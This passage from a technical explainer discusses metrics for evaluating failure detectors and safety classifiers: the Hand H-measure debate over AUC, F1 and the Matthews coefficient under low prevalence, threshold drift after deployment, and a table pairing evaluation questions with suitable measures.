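That result follows largely from the default weights. Only about 3% of the weight falls on cases where a missed failure is more than nine times as bad as a false alarm, and operators of failure detectors will often think it is much worse than that. *A better Beta for the H measure of classification performance* (Hand and Anagnostopoulos, 2012) proposes a different default for very unequal classes. The weight peaks where the costs are inversely proportional to the class sizes, which at 1% prevalence makes a missed failure 99 times as bad as a false alarm. But the distribution is wide, and H is still only about 0.2 for A and 0.49 for B, even though an operator who thought a missed failure was 99 times as bad would be better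 off with A. Hand recommends that anyone who knows something about the costs use their own distribution and report the default alongside it.

### Replies to Hand

In the main reply to Hand, *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance* (2011), Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri accept his mathematics but reject his assumption that the user always picks the best threshold for the costs of errors. The best threshold on one dataset may not be the best on the next, as happened with Gao's alarms for agents.

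In their version, the threshold is the score of a randomly chosen case, independent of the costs, and all cost ratios, adjusted for class sizes, are equally likely. The expected loss is then 1/4 + (1 − AUC)/2 for every detector, so AUC no longer implies different costs for different detectors. Even a perfect detector has an expected loss of 1/4, because a random threshold is often a bad one.

This answers the charge of incoherence but doesn't make AUC more useful to an operator. A threshold set at the score of a random output would flag half of all outputs on average, and an operator with limited staff wouldn't choose thresholds that way. Flach and colleagues also point out that AUC as a measure of ranking doesn't involve costs, so Hand's objection doesn't affect that use. For those who want to assume the best thresholds, they recommend the area under a plot of the lowest loss against the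 costs, which they find simpler than H. *Visualization of Tradeoff in Evaluation* (2015) calls the distributional assumptions behind H arbitrary, a word Hand had already used for his choice of default.

In *When is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve an appropriate measure...* (2013), Hand and Anagnostopoulos later argued that AUC's incoherence remains even without any mention of costs. But they made an exception for cases where staff can investigate only a fixed share of people or transactions. Different detectors then need different thresholds, and AUC is coherent.

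The exception describes most operators of failure detectors, but it doesn't do much to justify using AUC, because AUC treats every share from 0% to 100% as equally likely. A finds an average of 92 of the 100 failures across all budgets from zero to 10,000 reviews, and B finds 75. Hand and Anagnostopoulos say this assumption is seldom if ever appropriate, and that anyone who knows the share should count correct and incorrect classifications directly. Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri (2012), on the other side of the debate, give similar advice. They recommend choosing thresholds by whatever method fits the available information about deployment, then comparing expected losses.

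### F1 and the Matthews correlation coefficient

Many papers instead report a single number for one threshold. F1 combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × failures caught / (2 × failures caught + false alarms + missed failures)

Maximizing F1 implies a relative cost of errors that varies between detectors, even though F1 counts false alarms and missed failures equally in its denominator. F1 is highest when the detector flags cases whose risk of failure is above half the maximum F1. At 1% prevalence, the maximum is 0.32 for A and 0.66 for B, so the thresholds are 16% and 33%. Someone who maximizes F1 therefore treats a caught failure as worth about five false alarms when using A and two when using B. Hand objected to AUC for the same reason, that the implied costs depend on the detector.

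The Matthews correlation coefficient is the correlation between alerts and failures, with each coded as 0 or 1. It ranges from −1 to 1, and a random detector scores about 0. Unlike F1, it counts correctly ignored non-failures, and swapping the two classes doesn't change it. This symmetry is a disadvantage when one kind of error is much worse than the other, because the formula has no way to weight them differently.

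F1 and the Matthews coefficient both change with prevalence because the number of false alarms grows with the number of non-failures. With a false positive rate of 1% and a recall of 37%, detector A has an F1 of 0.54 and a Matthews coefficient of 0.46 in a balanced test set. At 1% prevalence, the same threshold gives an F1 of 0.32 and a Matthews coefficient of 0.31. Neither measure is suitable for comparing detectors tested at different prevalences. Net benefit is a better choice for anyone who can estimate the costs of errors.

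### Matching the measure to the question

A detector's threshold may stop working when the traffic changes, whichever measure was used to choose the detector. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) tested automatic checks for such changes on four safety classifiers. The checks raised an alarm after the change in 91.5% of 800 trials, but also in 5.6% of the paired control trials without a change. After an alarm, an operator still has to label some recent outputs to find out whether recall or the false positive rate has worsened.

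| Question | Measure | Data needed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the score carry any signal? | AUC with a confidence interval, or a significance test | Labelled failures and non-failures, in any proportion | A weak detector can pass, and a signal that is high for some failures and low for others can fail |
| Which detector is better for this review budget? | Failures found among the highest-scoring outputs, up to the budget | The number of reviews, and a test set with realistic prevalence or reweighted to match it | Doesn't show whether the last reviews are worth doing |
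| Which detector is better for these costs? | Net benefit, or a decision curve if the costs are uncertain | A range for the relative cost of the two errors, prevalence, and calibrated risks or a threshold chosen on separate data | Assumes that every false alarm costs the same and ignores staff limits |
| Will the threshold hold? | Recall and false positive rate at a locked threshold, then the share of outputs that raise alerts after deployment | New tasks or later data, with enough independent non-failures for the intended rate | Can't rule out future changes, and a fall in recall is hard to notice without new labels |
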